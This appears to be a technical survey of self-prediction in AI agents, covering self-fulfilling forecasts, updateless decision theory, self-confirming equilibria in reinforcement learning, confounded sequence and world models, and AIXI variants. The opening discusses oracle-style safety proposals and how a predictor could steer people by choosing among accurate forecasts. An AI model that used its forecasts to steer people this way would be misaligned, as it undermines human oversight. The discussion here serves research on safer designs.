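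- The patient can pay the adviser according to whether the treatment works, which makes it worthwhile to recommend the better one. A small bonus for accuracy, too small to outweigh the difference between the treatments, then makes the forecast for the chosen treatment accurate as well.
- Whoever pays the adviser can observe several patients, estimate how unpredictable the results were, and subtract this from the adviser's error. Both strategies above then have an expected error of zero, so the lie earns nothing.

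The second remedy also leaves the lie about the untaken treatment unpunished. To punish it, some patients would have to take that treatment, much as an agent has to explore to learn what the $10 is worth.

### Who picks the accurate forecast

Some safety researchers propose building AI systems that only answer questions, hoping these systems will have no goals of their own. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that such a system could influence the world if it had several accurate answers to choose from. An older suggestion is to ask the system what would happen if nobody read its answer. Heitzig objects that someone does read the answer, so it describes a situation that does not occur. Suppose the agent with f(p) = 3p² − 2p³ acts 40% of the time when it hears no prediction. The system would answer 0.4, but an agent that heard this answer would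 act only 35.2% of the time.

Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule set in advance. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if people acted on any part of it, including the probability if they heard nothing, and the system reports the smallest such set. In a simpler version, the answer must be an interval. Suppose f is continuous and never decreases, and the response to a range always lies between the lowest and highest responses to its members. The interval then runs from the probability without a forecast to the accurate forecast that repeated correction would reach. For this agent, the answer would be "0 to 0.4". If it acted 60% of the time without a forecast, the answer would be "0.6 to 1".

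Such a set always exists, but it may be uninformative. For a deterministic agent that does the opposite of any definite forecast, the set would contain both 0 and 1. Heitzig also describes a variant that includes every accurate single forecast. In the example of a startup whose success could be forecast accurately at 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, the variant gives 0.1 to 0.9, while the original rule never reaches 0.8 or 0.9. The designer still has to choose between the rules without knowing which questions people will ask.

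In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) separate choosing a forecast from making predictions. Their predictor estimates what would happen if the system announced a given forecast, and its training never rewards it for the consequences of its announcements. Separate code then selects among the forecasts that would be accurate if announced, using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. If none would be accurate, the code can pick one that comes close. Selecting a forecast still steers people, so the safety of this step depends on the criteria.

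### Choosing a self-fulfilling belief

The agent could also make the selection itself. Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and others developed this idea as fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT. The agent starts with a function b, which takes any probabilities it might adopt and returns those it would expect to be correct if it adopted them. It then follows two rules:

1. Adopt only probabilities p for which b(p) = p.
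2. Among these, adopt the ones with the highest expected utility.

An agent choosing between the two bills might know that it will take whichever bill it is sure of taking. Being certain of either choice satisfies the first rule, and the second rule selects "I will take the $10". The self-prediction is the decision, much as in Joyce's account of people becoming certain of what they will do. The agent needs no separate list of actions, because an action is a part of the world that depends on the agent's beliefs.

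The difficulty is learning what responds. Suppose a robot's motor turns on with probability 3p² − 2p³, where p is the robot's probability that it will turn on. The robot wants it on, so p = 1 would be ideal. It gives equal weight to the true response and to a false hypothesis, under which the motor turns on with probability p/2. Averaging them gives

b(p) = 1.5p² − p³ + 0.25p

The only solution of b(p) = p between 0 and 1 is now p = 0. The robot is certain that the motor will stay off, and it does. Both hypotheses predicted this, so the false one never loses credibility. The robot is in the same position as the agent that never takes the $10.

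Learning works better near stable fixed points. If the robot's probability were 0.9, the motor would turn on 97.2% of the time, which would be evidence for hypotheses that gave a higher probability. Near an unstable fixed point, the evidence moves the robot's probability away from that point. It would therefore be very hard to learn to control a motor wired so that 1/2 was stable and 0 and 1 were not. A designer could wire the motor to favour whatever outcome the robot prefers, but then the wiring would partly determine the decision.

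### Settling the response beforehand

If an agent's responses determine which forecasts a predictor can make, it seems wise to choose those responses before hearing a forecast. Demski and Garrabrant use a card game to show what this can achieve. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high, so he does best by stating his true belief. He can't see Alice, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

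| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Show only a low card | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Show only a high card | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Always show the card | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |

If Alice shows only low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high. No policy can beat hiding every card. If Bob understands her policy, his probabilities must average 1/2, so the average of their squares is at least 1/4.

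Now suppose Alice looks at her card and sees that it is low. Showing it would reduce her loss from 25¢ to nothing. If she decides at this point, she will show it. Bob knows that she decides this way, so whenever she doesn't show her card, he will know it is high. She can keep a high card secret only if she would also hide a low one.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) tells her to hide it. The agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to before learning anything. In symbols, it chooses the policy π with the highest value of

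Σ P(w) · U(w, π)

where w ranges over the possible situations, P(w) is the probability it gave to each at the start, and U(w, π) is the worth of what happens there if it follows π. It then carries out its part of π without recalculating P. Proof-based updateless agents apply the same idea using proofs instead of probabilities. Faced with a predictor that announces forecasts, an updateless agent chooses its whole response function f. With the two bills, it can choose to take the $10 whatever it hears, and the predictor can no longer steer it.

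Alice may resent this policy. When she holds a low card, she gives up 25¢ to reduce what she would have lost with a high card, which she knows she didn't get. The sacrifice also makes sense only if Bob can predict her. If he treated every hidden card as equally likely to be high or low, showing only low cards would cost her an average of 12.5¢, half as much as hiding every card.

### When "before" is unclear

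Alice's earlier self could consider both cards because the rules of the game listed them. Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. An idealised Bayesian agent can, because it assigns a probability to every possibility from the start. An embedded agent is smaller than its world and has to think of new possibilities later, so its earlier self may have no policy for its current situation, or one based on a poor understanding of it.

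An agent whose reasoning takes time also has no obvious moment to choose. Suppose the card is high if the millionth digit of π is odd and low if it is even. The digit was always fixed, but there was a time before Alice had calculated it. If she chooses a policy before she knows the digit, she will hide the card. If she already knows that the digit is even when she first hears of the game, she would have to evaluate policies as though it might have been odd, and decide what else in arithmetic would then have been different.

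An agent that chooses its policy very early, like the one in *Predictable Exploration*, avoids such knowledge, but it is still unclear how early is best. Demski and Garrabrant call the missing theory *logical updatelessness* and list it as an open problem.

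## World models learned from the agent's own behaviour

Many AI agents learn how the world responds to them from a record of what they have already done. In *model-based reinforcement learning*, an agent repeats three steps:

1. It acts, and records each situation, its action and what followed.
2. It fits a world model, a learned predictor of what it will observe, to the record.
3. It uses the model to work out which actions bring the most reward, and adopts a policy of taking them.

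After each update, the agent acts on its new policy, so the world model learns only from what happened under the agent's own policies. Some world models also predict the agent's actions. Even when a model doesn't, the agent's habits determine which predictions have any supporting evidence.

### Beliefs that experience never tests

An agent that starts out believing the $10 bill is worth nothing, and never explores, takes the $5 every time. Its model's predictions about the $5 keep coming true, so the agent sees no errors, but it never tests the model's prediction about the $10.

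Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine (1993) define it in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* as a situation in which each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens in play. The players may still be wrong about situations that their choices never bring about. In the case of the two bills, the environment takes the place of the other players.

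Fudenberg and Levine (2008) point out that acting on a mistaken belief sometimes corrects it. An agent that overrates an action will take it and get a worse result than it expected. But it may never take an action it underrates, so it has to experiment to discover that mistake.

An agent needs to experiment however much it plans. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tests Dyna, a 1990 design in which the agent rehearses with its model between real steps. In a small maze, agents that rehearsed 50 times per step reached the goal an average of 52 times in 3,000 steps, while agents that never rehearsed reached it 3.5 times. After 1,000 steps, the only gap in a wall moved to the other end. The agents' models still predicted that the old route would work. Random moves eventually led the rehearsing agents to the new gap. If a shorter route had opened while the old one still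 worked, an agent that never experimented would have had no reason to change its model.

Experiments can also fail to help if no version of the agent's model fits the world. Suppose an agent assumes that all bills are worth the same, and that reaching for the $10 takes effort worth $1. If it takes the $10 in 1% of rounds, the value that best fits its record is 0.99 × $5 + 0.01 × $10 = $5.05. It expects $4.05 from the $10 after the effort, so it keeps taking the $5. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk--Nash Equilibria* (2026) studies cases like this, where a policy is best under a wrong model and that model is the best available fit to the data the policy produces.

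Even someone who knows exactly how the world works can compute a self-confirming answer. *Equilibrium World Models* (Schaab and Scheidegger, 2026) examines neural networks that solve economic models. The usual training method checks a network's policy only in situations that the policy itself leads to, so the network can be badly wrong about rare disasters. Schaab and Scheidegger also train on disasters and other unusual situations. In a model of several countries, their method found a verified solution from nearly all of its random starting points, while the usual method found none. They could generate the missing situations because they knew the economy's equations. An agent that is still learning how its world works has to explore to learn about such situations.

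Schaab and Scheidegger also describe a model that predicts the future from the present situation alone, without taking the action as an input. This builds in the assumption that the agent will do what its policy already prescribes. In their example, spending on protection makes disasters less likely, but the model assigns no value to changing that spending.

Although the agent stuck on the $5 doesn't forecast its own action, it is in the same trap as the agent in Garrabrant's market of bettors. It lacks data about the $10, and collecting more data doesn't help while it keeps choosing the $5. The proof-searching agent's mistake has a different source, since that agent has the universe's full code and isn't missing any data.

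### Models that predict actions and observations together

A *sequence model* learns to continue a record in which actions and observations alternate. It becomes an agent when it predicts the next action and then carries out the prediction, so it chooses what to do by predicting what it will do. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use an example with two boxes to show how this goes wrong.

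One box holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of the expert, which don't show what the expert knew. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that the expert opens. In the recordings, a always equals θ, so the model correctly learns

P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ | a) = 1

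An agent now uses the model to act. It has no idea where the prize is, so it opens a box at random. The model predicts a prize with certainty whichever box the agent picks, because in the recordings the choice of a box was proof that the prize was in it. The agent's own choice proves nothing, and the correct prediction is

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = 1/2

The two calculations differ in the same way as the formulas for EDT and CDT. *Conditioning* on the action changes the probabilities of its possible causes, but *intervening* on it does not.

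With only two boxes, the mistake doesn't affect the choice, because both look equally good. But suppose the prize is worth 1 and the frog −1, and the agent could take a sure 0.5 instead of opening a box. Opening a box is worth 0 on average, but the model's estimate is 1, so the agent turns down the 0.5.

Over many rounds, the mistake can feed on itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best machine and picks it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. The agent imitates the expert without knowing which machine is best. Suppose it happens to pick machine 3. The odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other given machine, should then change as follows:

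| Result | Agent conditions on its choice | Agent treats its choice as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | Multiply by 6 × 3 = 18 | Multiply by 3 |
| No payout | Multiply by 6 × 1/3 = 2 | Multiply by 1/3 |

The factor of 6 is 0.6/0.1, the evidence that an expert's choice would provide. An agent that conditions on its own choices therefore becomes more confident in a machine each time it plays it, even when it loses. Ortega and colleagues report three runs of 20 rounds for each method. Two of the three conditioning agents settled on a wrong machine, and one of them played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds. In the last five rounds of each run, the conditioning agents chose the best machine 5 times out of 15, while the intervening agents chose it 14 times. Three runs per method is a small sample, but the difference can be explained by the updates in the table.

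### What the repair requires

Treating an action as an intervention requires knowing what causes what. If opening a box caused the prize to appear in it, the recordings would look the same, but the model's certainty would be justified. The model also has to represent θ, the information that the expert had and the recordings lack, so a model of choices and results alone can't make the correction.

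Ortega and colleagues show that training can build in the correction if the expert is available. After the agent acts, the expert reveals what they would have done in its place, and training moves the agent's predictions towards that answer. The agent's own action goes into the record, so the agent learns not to treat it as a sign of expert knowledge.

They left open how to do this with recordings alone. When the agent picks a different box from the expert, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Another recording may begin with the agent's choice, but the prize may have been somewhere else that day. They stress that the difficulty remains even if the recordings contain every possible sequence, so a shortage of data isn't the cause.

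Economists and statisticians have ways to estimate an action's effect despite hidden information, each with its own assumptions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the example of a hospital that admits some newborns to intensive care, based partly on signs of illness that its records omit. Travel time to the hospital can be used to estimate the effect of admission, provided that it affects admission and has no other effect on health. Suppose the hospital admits 60% of newborns who live nearby and 40% of those who live far away, and 97% of the nearby group and 96% of the distant group survive. Admission then raises survival by 0.01/0.20, or 5 percentage points. The method relies on something that changes the action for reasons unrelated to the hidden information. Random exploration also provides this.

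No repair is needed if the agent can see everything relevant that the expert saw, because conditioning and intervening then give the same answer. If the agent's observations reveal most of that information, the difference is small.

Unlike the agent that takes the $5, the two-box agent misjudges an action that it does take and that the recordings cover well. It is more like the agent that feared a cosmic ray. Both infer from an action what must have caused it, then value the action as though that cause were present.

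### Mistaking luck for skill

In a related design, a model predicts what the agent would do if things turned out well. The Decision Transformer, a well-known example, learns from past episodes to predict each action from the situation and the total reward that followed. To use it, one specifies a high total reward and carries out the actions it predicts.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that this fails when rewards depend on chance. In their simplest task, one action always pays 1 and two others are gambles. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. A random policy collected the data, choosing each action equally often. Among the episodes that paid 1, two-thirds therefore used the safe action and one-third used this gamble. An agent that is asked for a reward of 1 and copies those episodes earns

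2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

on average, though it could have had 1 every time. More data would only reproduce these proportions more exactly.

Paster and colleagues prove that such an agent can reliably reach a target only if selecting the episodes that reached it leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. Selecting the episodes with a reward of 1 breaks this condition, because the gamble always wins in those episodes. Their method, ESPER, groups episodes by what the agent did rather than by luck, then replaces each episode's reward with its group's average. The winning gambles now count as −2.5, so a request for 1 leads to the safe action.

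They compared the methods on this task and on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where an agent scores 1 if it builds a tile worth 128. The table gives the best average score of each method over three training runs, including a conventional method that estimates the value of each action:

| Method | Gambling | 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | −0.02 | 0.57 |
| Conventional value estimates | 1.0 | 0.70 |
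| ESPER | 1.0 | 0.81 |

In the game 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better when trained on 5 million frames than on 5% of them. ESPER improved with more data, but it needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its training can be sensitive to settings.

This differs from the five-and-ten problem because the data here cover every action, and because the choice between the bills involves no luck. A Decision Transformer conditioned on a return of $10 would take the $10 bill if its data contained episodes in which the agent had done so. If the agent had only ever taken the $5, no episode would match that return. The model would have to predict an action under a condition that has probability zero in its data, so its prediction would be arbitrary.

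### Habits that hide what matters

An agent can also play the role of the expert, acting on information that its own world model lacks. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a road only when the light is green, and its world model leaves out the light to save computation. Every crossing in the robot's record is safe, so a planner that relies on the model will send the robot across on red. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) identified this flaw in models that predict only part of what an agent observes, and proposed a family of models that avoid it. As *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains, the flawed models omit observations that the policy used to choose actions, so their predictions can fail when the policy changes.

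A learning agent can discard important information by itself. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this *policy confounding*. In one of their mazes, a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals gives a reward of +1 rather than −1. A trained agent takes the upper path after one colour and the lower path after the other. Once it is on a path, its location reveals the colour, so it can forget the signal and still reach the right goal. But if something moves it to the other path, it goes to the wrong goal.

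Their definition uses the same distinction as the two boxes. Let Φ be the part of the situation that the agent keeps track of. The policy confounds Φ if the reward expected from an action, or what happens next, depends on whether the agent reached Φ by following its policy or someone set Φ from outside. An agent that walks to the green goal by its usual route always earns 1, but if someone put it there, it might earn 1 or lose 1, depending on the signal.

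Suau and colleagues trained agents in three small mazes, with 10 runs for each setting, and tested them after forcing them off their usual routes. In the maze with the coloured signal, patches of ice pushed them onto the other path. They compared two standard learning methods:

- PPO learns only from its current policy's actions. In all three mazes its test scores rose at first, then fell as it settled into a route.
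- DQN also learns from a store of older experiences. With 100,000 stored experiences it did as well on the test as in training. With 10,000, its test scores fell, because recent and nearly identical journeys filled the store.

Continued exploration helped. In the maze with the signal, DQN with the small store passed the test if it kept acting at random 10% of the time, and PPO passed if random actions replaced 20% of its own. In another maze, where the agent has to fetch a key before opening a door, random actions were not enough.

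Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, finds that a common training technique also weakens these habits. Instead of reinforcing an action according to its value Q, the technique uses its *advantage*, which is Q minus the average value in all the situations that look the same to the agent. Suau shows that this equals

(1 − p) × (Q − Q′)

where p is how often this combination of situation and action occurs among those that look alike, and Q′ is the average value of the others. A combination that makes up 99% of the agent's experience gets a weight of 0.01, and one that makes up 1% gets 0.99. In three simple environments, agents trained on advantages coped with unfamiliar routes, and agents trained on Q did not. The technique can only strengthen lessons from rare events that do occur.

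Policy confounding is partly due to a lack of varied data, which is why a larger store of old experiences helps. It also resembles the five-and-ten problem, because the agent's shortcut is reliable only as long as it behaves as usual. But the agent in the maze may already be taking the best route, so its mistake does no harm until something pushes it off course, whereas the agent choosing between the two bills loses $5 every round.

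### World models that generate video

Many recent world models generate video. Given a camera image and a proposed action, they produce a video of what would happen, and a planner picks the action whose video shows the best outcome. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that the demonstrations used for training come from skilled people, who choose actions that suit the situation. A model can then learn to show the usual successful result and ignore the action it receives, much as the two-box model predicts a prize whichever box the agent opens.

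Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, tested 12 configurations of such models. They changed successful robot actions so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing an object too early, and measured how often the models predicted the failure. One comparison involved DreamDojo, a robot world model, before and after further training on recordings of a humanoid robot, most of which showed successes:

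| Model | Completes the task in its video, given a correct action | Predicts failure, given an action that should fail |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14% | 48.7% |
| After further training | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18% | 12.8% |
| After further training | 92% | 12.8% |

The further training made the models much better at showing success, but no better at recognising failure. Larger models did not help either. Wan 2.1, a video model, had the highest score for predicting failure, at 87.2%, but completed only 58% of tasks when given correct instructions.

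Much of this is an ordinary lack of data. Yang and colleagues note that people who assemble robot datasets often leave out failures, so the gap doesn't come from the robot's own choices. The resulting errors are also easier to correct because the model overestimates the robot's chance of success. A robot that acts on the model's predictions will try the weak grip and drop the object, and the model can improve if someone keeps the recording.

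Current models respond to actions at least somewhat. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) tested three world models with correct, absent and reversed actions over 256 episodes per task. All three predicted the real outcome less accurately when the action was wrong. This does not show that they would correctly predict the outcome of a rarely tried action.

Developers are also building *world-action models*, which use video prediction to help choose a robot's actions. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) compares six ways to connect video and actions, including predicting both jointly and predicting video from actions. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026) finds that a model chooses actions better if its training includes predicting video from the action that the robot took. This teaches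 the model what followed each action in the recordings, so if the demonstrator knew something that the camera didn't show, the model still learns P(prize | a) and not P(prize | do(a)).

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) offers a test of when to trust a model's plans. The method, CURE, compares the planner's policy with each fixed action by taking the advantage the model predicts for the policy and subtracting a penalty. The penalty grows with the model's measured error and with how poorly the data cover the actions involved. If the result is clearly negative for any fixed action, the model fails the test.

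CURE then distinguishes actions that are rare in the data from actions that are missing. Giving rare examples more weight in training can correct the model's predictions about a rare action, but a missing action has no examples to reweight. If the model predicts that the planner's choice beats a poorly covered action, and the data can't confirm this, CURE has the agent try the poorly covered action. In the example with the two bills, this rule would have the agent try taking the $10.

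It also calculates how many recordings of each action to aim for. With n recordings, B possible actions and a limit M on the weight of any training example, each action should appear in at least n/(B × M) recordings. For 10,000 recordings, 5 actions and a limit of 20, that is 100 recordings, or 1% of the data. An action with 30 recordings is 70 short, and an untried action is 100 short.

Kim and colleagues measured how much worse each decision was than the best available one. In a simulated task of pushing objects around a table, this loss averaged 0.06 for decisions that the test marked as trustworthy and 0.38 for the rest. The visual quality of the videos did not show which decisions were good. Given the same data, CURE's losses were 41–64% lower than those of world-action models and other common approaches.

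The test assumes that the recordings contain no hidden influence like the one in the two-box example, so that conditioning and intervening give the same answer. If they do contain one, a deluded model can pass the test. In the two-box example, recordings of the expert cover both boxes equally well and the model correctly predicts a prize in every one, so the test would measure no error.

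## Universal Bayesian agents that predict their own actions

A learned world model can go wrong because it is too simple, like the one that assumed all bills were worth the same. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, avoids this by considering every environment that a computer program could generate. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers use it as a standard for what an agent could achieve with unlimited computation. The original version doesn't predict its own actions, but later versions do, and they show which difficulties of self-prediction remain without limits on memory or speed.

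### AIXI and three self-models

AIXI acts in turns. In each turn it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward. Let h be the history so far and ν a possible environment. AIXI predicts the next percept by averaging over environments:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

Each environment ν starts with weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of its shortest program. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits shorter than another's starts with 1,024 times the weight. After each percept, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the environments that predicted it well. AIXI then finds the plan with the highest expected reward, counting later rewards for less, and takes that plan's first action.

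AIXI is outside its world, as Alexei is outside the video game he plays. Its hypotheses specify what would follow each action but not which action AIXI will take, so it never has to divide by the probability of its own action. AIXI also learns nothing about the world from choosing an action until the percept arrives.

In 2023, Catt and colleagues added a self-model to AIXI. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has AIXI's beliefs about environments and a second set of beliefs about which policy it is following. It updates the first set on its percepts and the second on its own actions. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest estimated value. It estimates each value by assuming that it will afterwards behave as its self-model predicts, rather than by planning far ahead.

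*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines *Joint AIXI* as an agent that predicts actions and percepts as one sequence, using a single distribution over everything a program could produce. The agent then plans as AIXI does.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, generalise this idea. The hypotheses of their *embedded Bayesian agents* are whole universes. A universe λ gives probabilities both for what the agent does and for what it then observes. Let ρ be the weighted average of all these universes. The agent updates its beliefs twice in every turn, once for its action and once for the percept:

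w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

w(λ | h, a, e) = w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a)

The term ρ(a | h) is the self-model, and ρ(e | h, a) is the model of the environment. The agent follows the policy with the highest expected reward, calculated with actions drawn from that policy and percepts drawn from ρ(e | h, a). Meulemans and colleagues call this choice rule an *embedded best response*.

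| Agent | What its hypotheses describe | Its own action changes its beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Environments | Nothing |
| Self-AIXI | Environments and policies, separately | Its policy |
| Joint AIXI | Sequences of actions and percepts | Its policy and its environment |
| Embedded Bayesian agent | Universes that contain the agent | Its policy and its environment |

### How an action becomes evidence

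In the first of the two updates, the agent treats its action as evidence about the world. Universes that assigned the action a high probability gain weight, and so do their predictions about everything else.

Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The first agent considers two universes equally likely. In universe A, each agent cooperates with probability 0.9, and in universe B, each cooperates with probability 0.1. In both universes, the agents choose independently, so neither action influences the other.

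| First agent's action | Weight of universe A after the action | Probability that the other cooperates | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.9 | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Defect | 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.36 |

An embedded Bayesian agent therefore cooperates. Self-AIXI would defect, because it would assign a 0.5 probability to the other player cooperating regardless of what Self-AIXI did, and so would value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2.

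This is EDT applied over a whole history. A CDT agent would update its beliefs about universes only on percepts. Meulemans and colleagues chose EDT partly because it makes this kind of cooperation possible, and partly because the prediction models in current AI systems estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions.

They measure how strongly a universe ties the agent to its environment by comparing the universe's weight with the product of the separate weights of its policy and its environment:

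S = log [w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν))]

In the example, universe A has weight 0.5, and its policy and environment each have weight 0.5 as well. The ratio is 0.5/(0.5 × 0.5) = 2, or one bit. If S is zero for every universe, the agent learns nothing about its environment from its actions, and it behaves like an agent with separate beliefs.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior favouring short programs will not make S zero everywhere. A program for a universe with two copies of one agent has to describe that agent only once, so it is much shorter than a program for a universe with two unrelated agents of similar complexity. They prove that such a prior always links the agent to its environment to some degree, whichever programming language is used to measure length.

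The slot-machine imitator studied by Ortega and colleagues also treated its own choices as evidence, and it drew the wrong conclusions because it mistook them for an expert's choices. Whether this kind of inference is sound depends on whether the agent's hypotheses describe the process that actually produces its actions.

### The grain of uncertainty

The update divides by ρ(a | h), so division by zero can occur again. Meulemans and colleagues avoid it much as Everitt and colleagues did, by requiring a *grain of uncertainty*, which means that the agent's model gives every possible history, and so every action, a positive probability. The agent can easily meet this requirement by adding to its model one universe in which all actions and percepts are random.

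Adding that universe gives the untaken action a value but does not make the value accurate. Suppose an agent choosing between the two bills cares only about the current round and considers two universes:

- In the first, with weight 0.999, the agent always takes the $5 and receives $5.
- In the second, with weight 0.001, it takes either bill at random. Whichever it takes, it receives nothing with probability 0.8, $5 with probability 0.1 and $10 with probability 0.1.

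Only in the second universe is there any chance that the agent takes the $10 bill. Conditional on that action, the second universe's weight rises to 1, and the expected value of taking the $10 bill is 0.1 × $5 + 0.1 × $10 = $1.50. The agent therefore takes the $5 bill and receives $5, as the first universe predicted, and the second universe's weight falls to about a twentieth of what it was. After 10 such rounds that weight is tiny, but the expected value of taking the $10 bill is still $1.50, because the second universe remains the only one in which the agent takes it.

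A richer prior would include universes in which the agent takes the $10 and receives $10. The expected value of taking the $10 would then depend on how much weight these universes have compared with those in which taking it ends badly. All of these universes can have the same history so far, so the agent can't learn from experience which kind it is in while it keeps taking the $5.

### The grain of truth

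If a Bayesian agent's prior gives positive weight to the true universe, a condition economists call a *grain of truth*, then the agent's predictions about the whole future converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. This holds even if the world is not stable or contains other agents that are also learning.

The guarantee covers only the history that actually happens. In the example with the two bills, the first universe is true, since the agent always takes the $5 and always receives $5. The agent therefore has both a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, but it still gets $5 less than it could have in every round.

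It is also hard to give a self-predicting agent a grain of truth, because the true universe contains the agent. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its hypotheses don't include a world with a second AIXI in it. Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't help for long. If one agent adds the other's policy to its hypotheses, its beliefs change, and its best policy may change too. The other agent's hypotheses may not include this new policy, and adding it can cause the same problem in reverse.

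Joint AIXI predicts its own actions using a distribution over what a list of programs can produce, but it chooses them by a procedure that no program on the list can carry out. Wyeth and Hutter could find no useful guarantee about the resulting actions, so they studied the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

The negative result for joint AIXI uses a very simple environment that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the percepts received shrinks towards zero as the sequence goes on, and the model never reliably learns that the percept copies the action. AIXI's ordinary model does learn this, whatever the actions are, because it doesn't predict them.

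The positive result depends on normalising the model's probabilities. Some programs stop before producing their next output, so the probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Normalising scales them up to total 1, so 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter show that a normalised model eventually predicts any deterministic environment correctly, even if an adversary picks the actions. They leave open whether this extends to environments with randomness.

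The sequences on which the original model fails are uncomputable, and joint AIXI might never produce one. The negative result therefore shows that the usual guarantee is missing, but not that the agent would behave badly.

### Reflective oracles

A *reflective oracle* can supply the missing grain of truth. It is an idealised device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", and the program may itself consult the oracle.

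A program can try to contradict the oracle. Suppose it asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Always answering yes would make that probability 0, and always answering no would make it 1, so both answers would be wrong. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering yes or no at random with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle may give either answer.

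Fallenstein and others proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. An agent that plans using one can belong to the class of programs it reasons about, so the class doesn't have to be enlarged endlessly to include the agent. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues use reflective oracles to build a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about that class. They also construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, which Catt and colleagues had assumed but not constructed.

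An ordinary program can approximate the oracle these agents use. The program's guesses eventually settle on the right answers, but nobody can tell at any given moment how close they are.

When a program runs forever without producing an output, the oracle may divide the missing probability arbitrarily between the outputs 0 and 1. To avoid this, Meulemans and colleagues offer the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers questions about the agent's whole weighted prediction instead of about single programs and leaves out the missing probability. However, all the agents that use it must share one prior, and each can ask only a limited number of questions per action, so no agent can plan infinitely far ahead.

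Both devices let an agent predict itself and others consistently. Neither gives the agent in the two-bills example any evidence about the $10.

### What such agents settle into

Meulemans and colleagues describe the long-run behaviour of their agents as a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. A group of agents is in one if it meets two conditions:

- Each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs.
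- Each agent's beliefs give the correct probabilities for everything that happens under the agents' actual policies.

This equilibrium resembles the self-confirming equilibrium of economics, except that agents may treat their own actions as evidence about what the others will do. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in a repeated game where everyone sees all the moves, agents with grains of truth and uncertainty come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium.

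Once an agent is certain of its action, its beliefs about the alternatives again involve division by zero. Meulemans and colleagues define them as limits of beliefs that leave some uncertainty. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself, with the payoffs given earlier. Suppose it gives probability 1 − ε to both cooperating and ε to both defecting. However small ε is, the other player is certain to defect if the agent does:

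P(other defects | I defect) = ε/ε = 1

Cooperating is therefore worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. Both players cooperate, as each expected, so mutual cooperation is a subjective embedded equilibrium. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, the standard equilibrium concept in game theory. A Nash equilibrium holds the other player's policy fixed, and defecting against a fixed cooperator yields 3.

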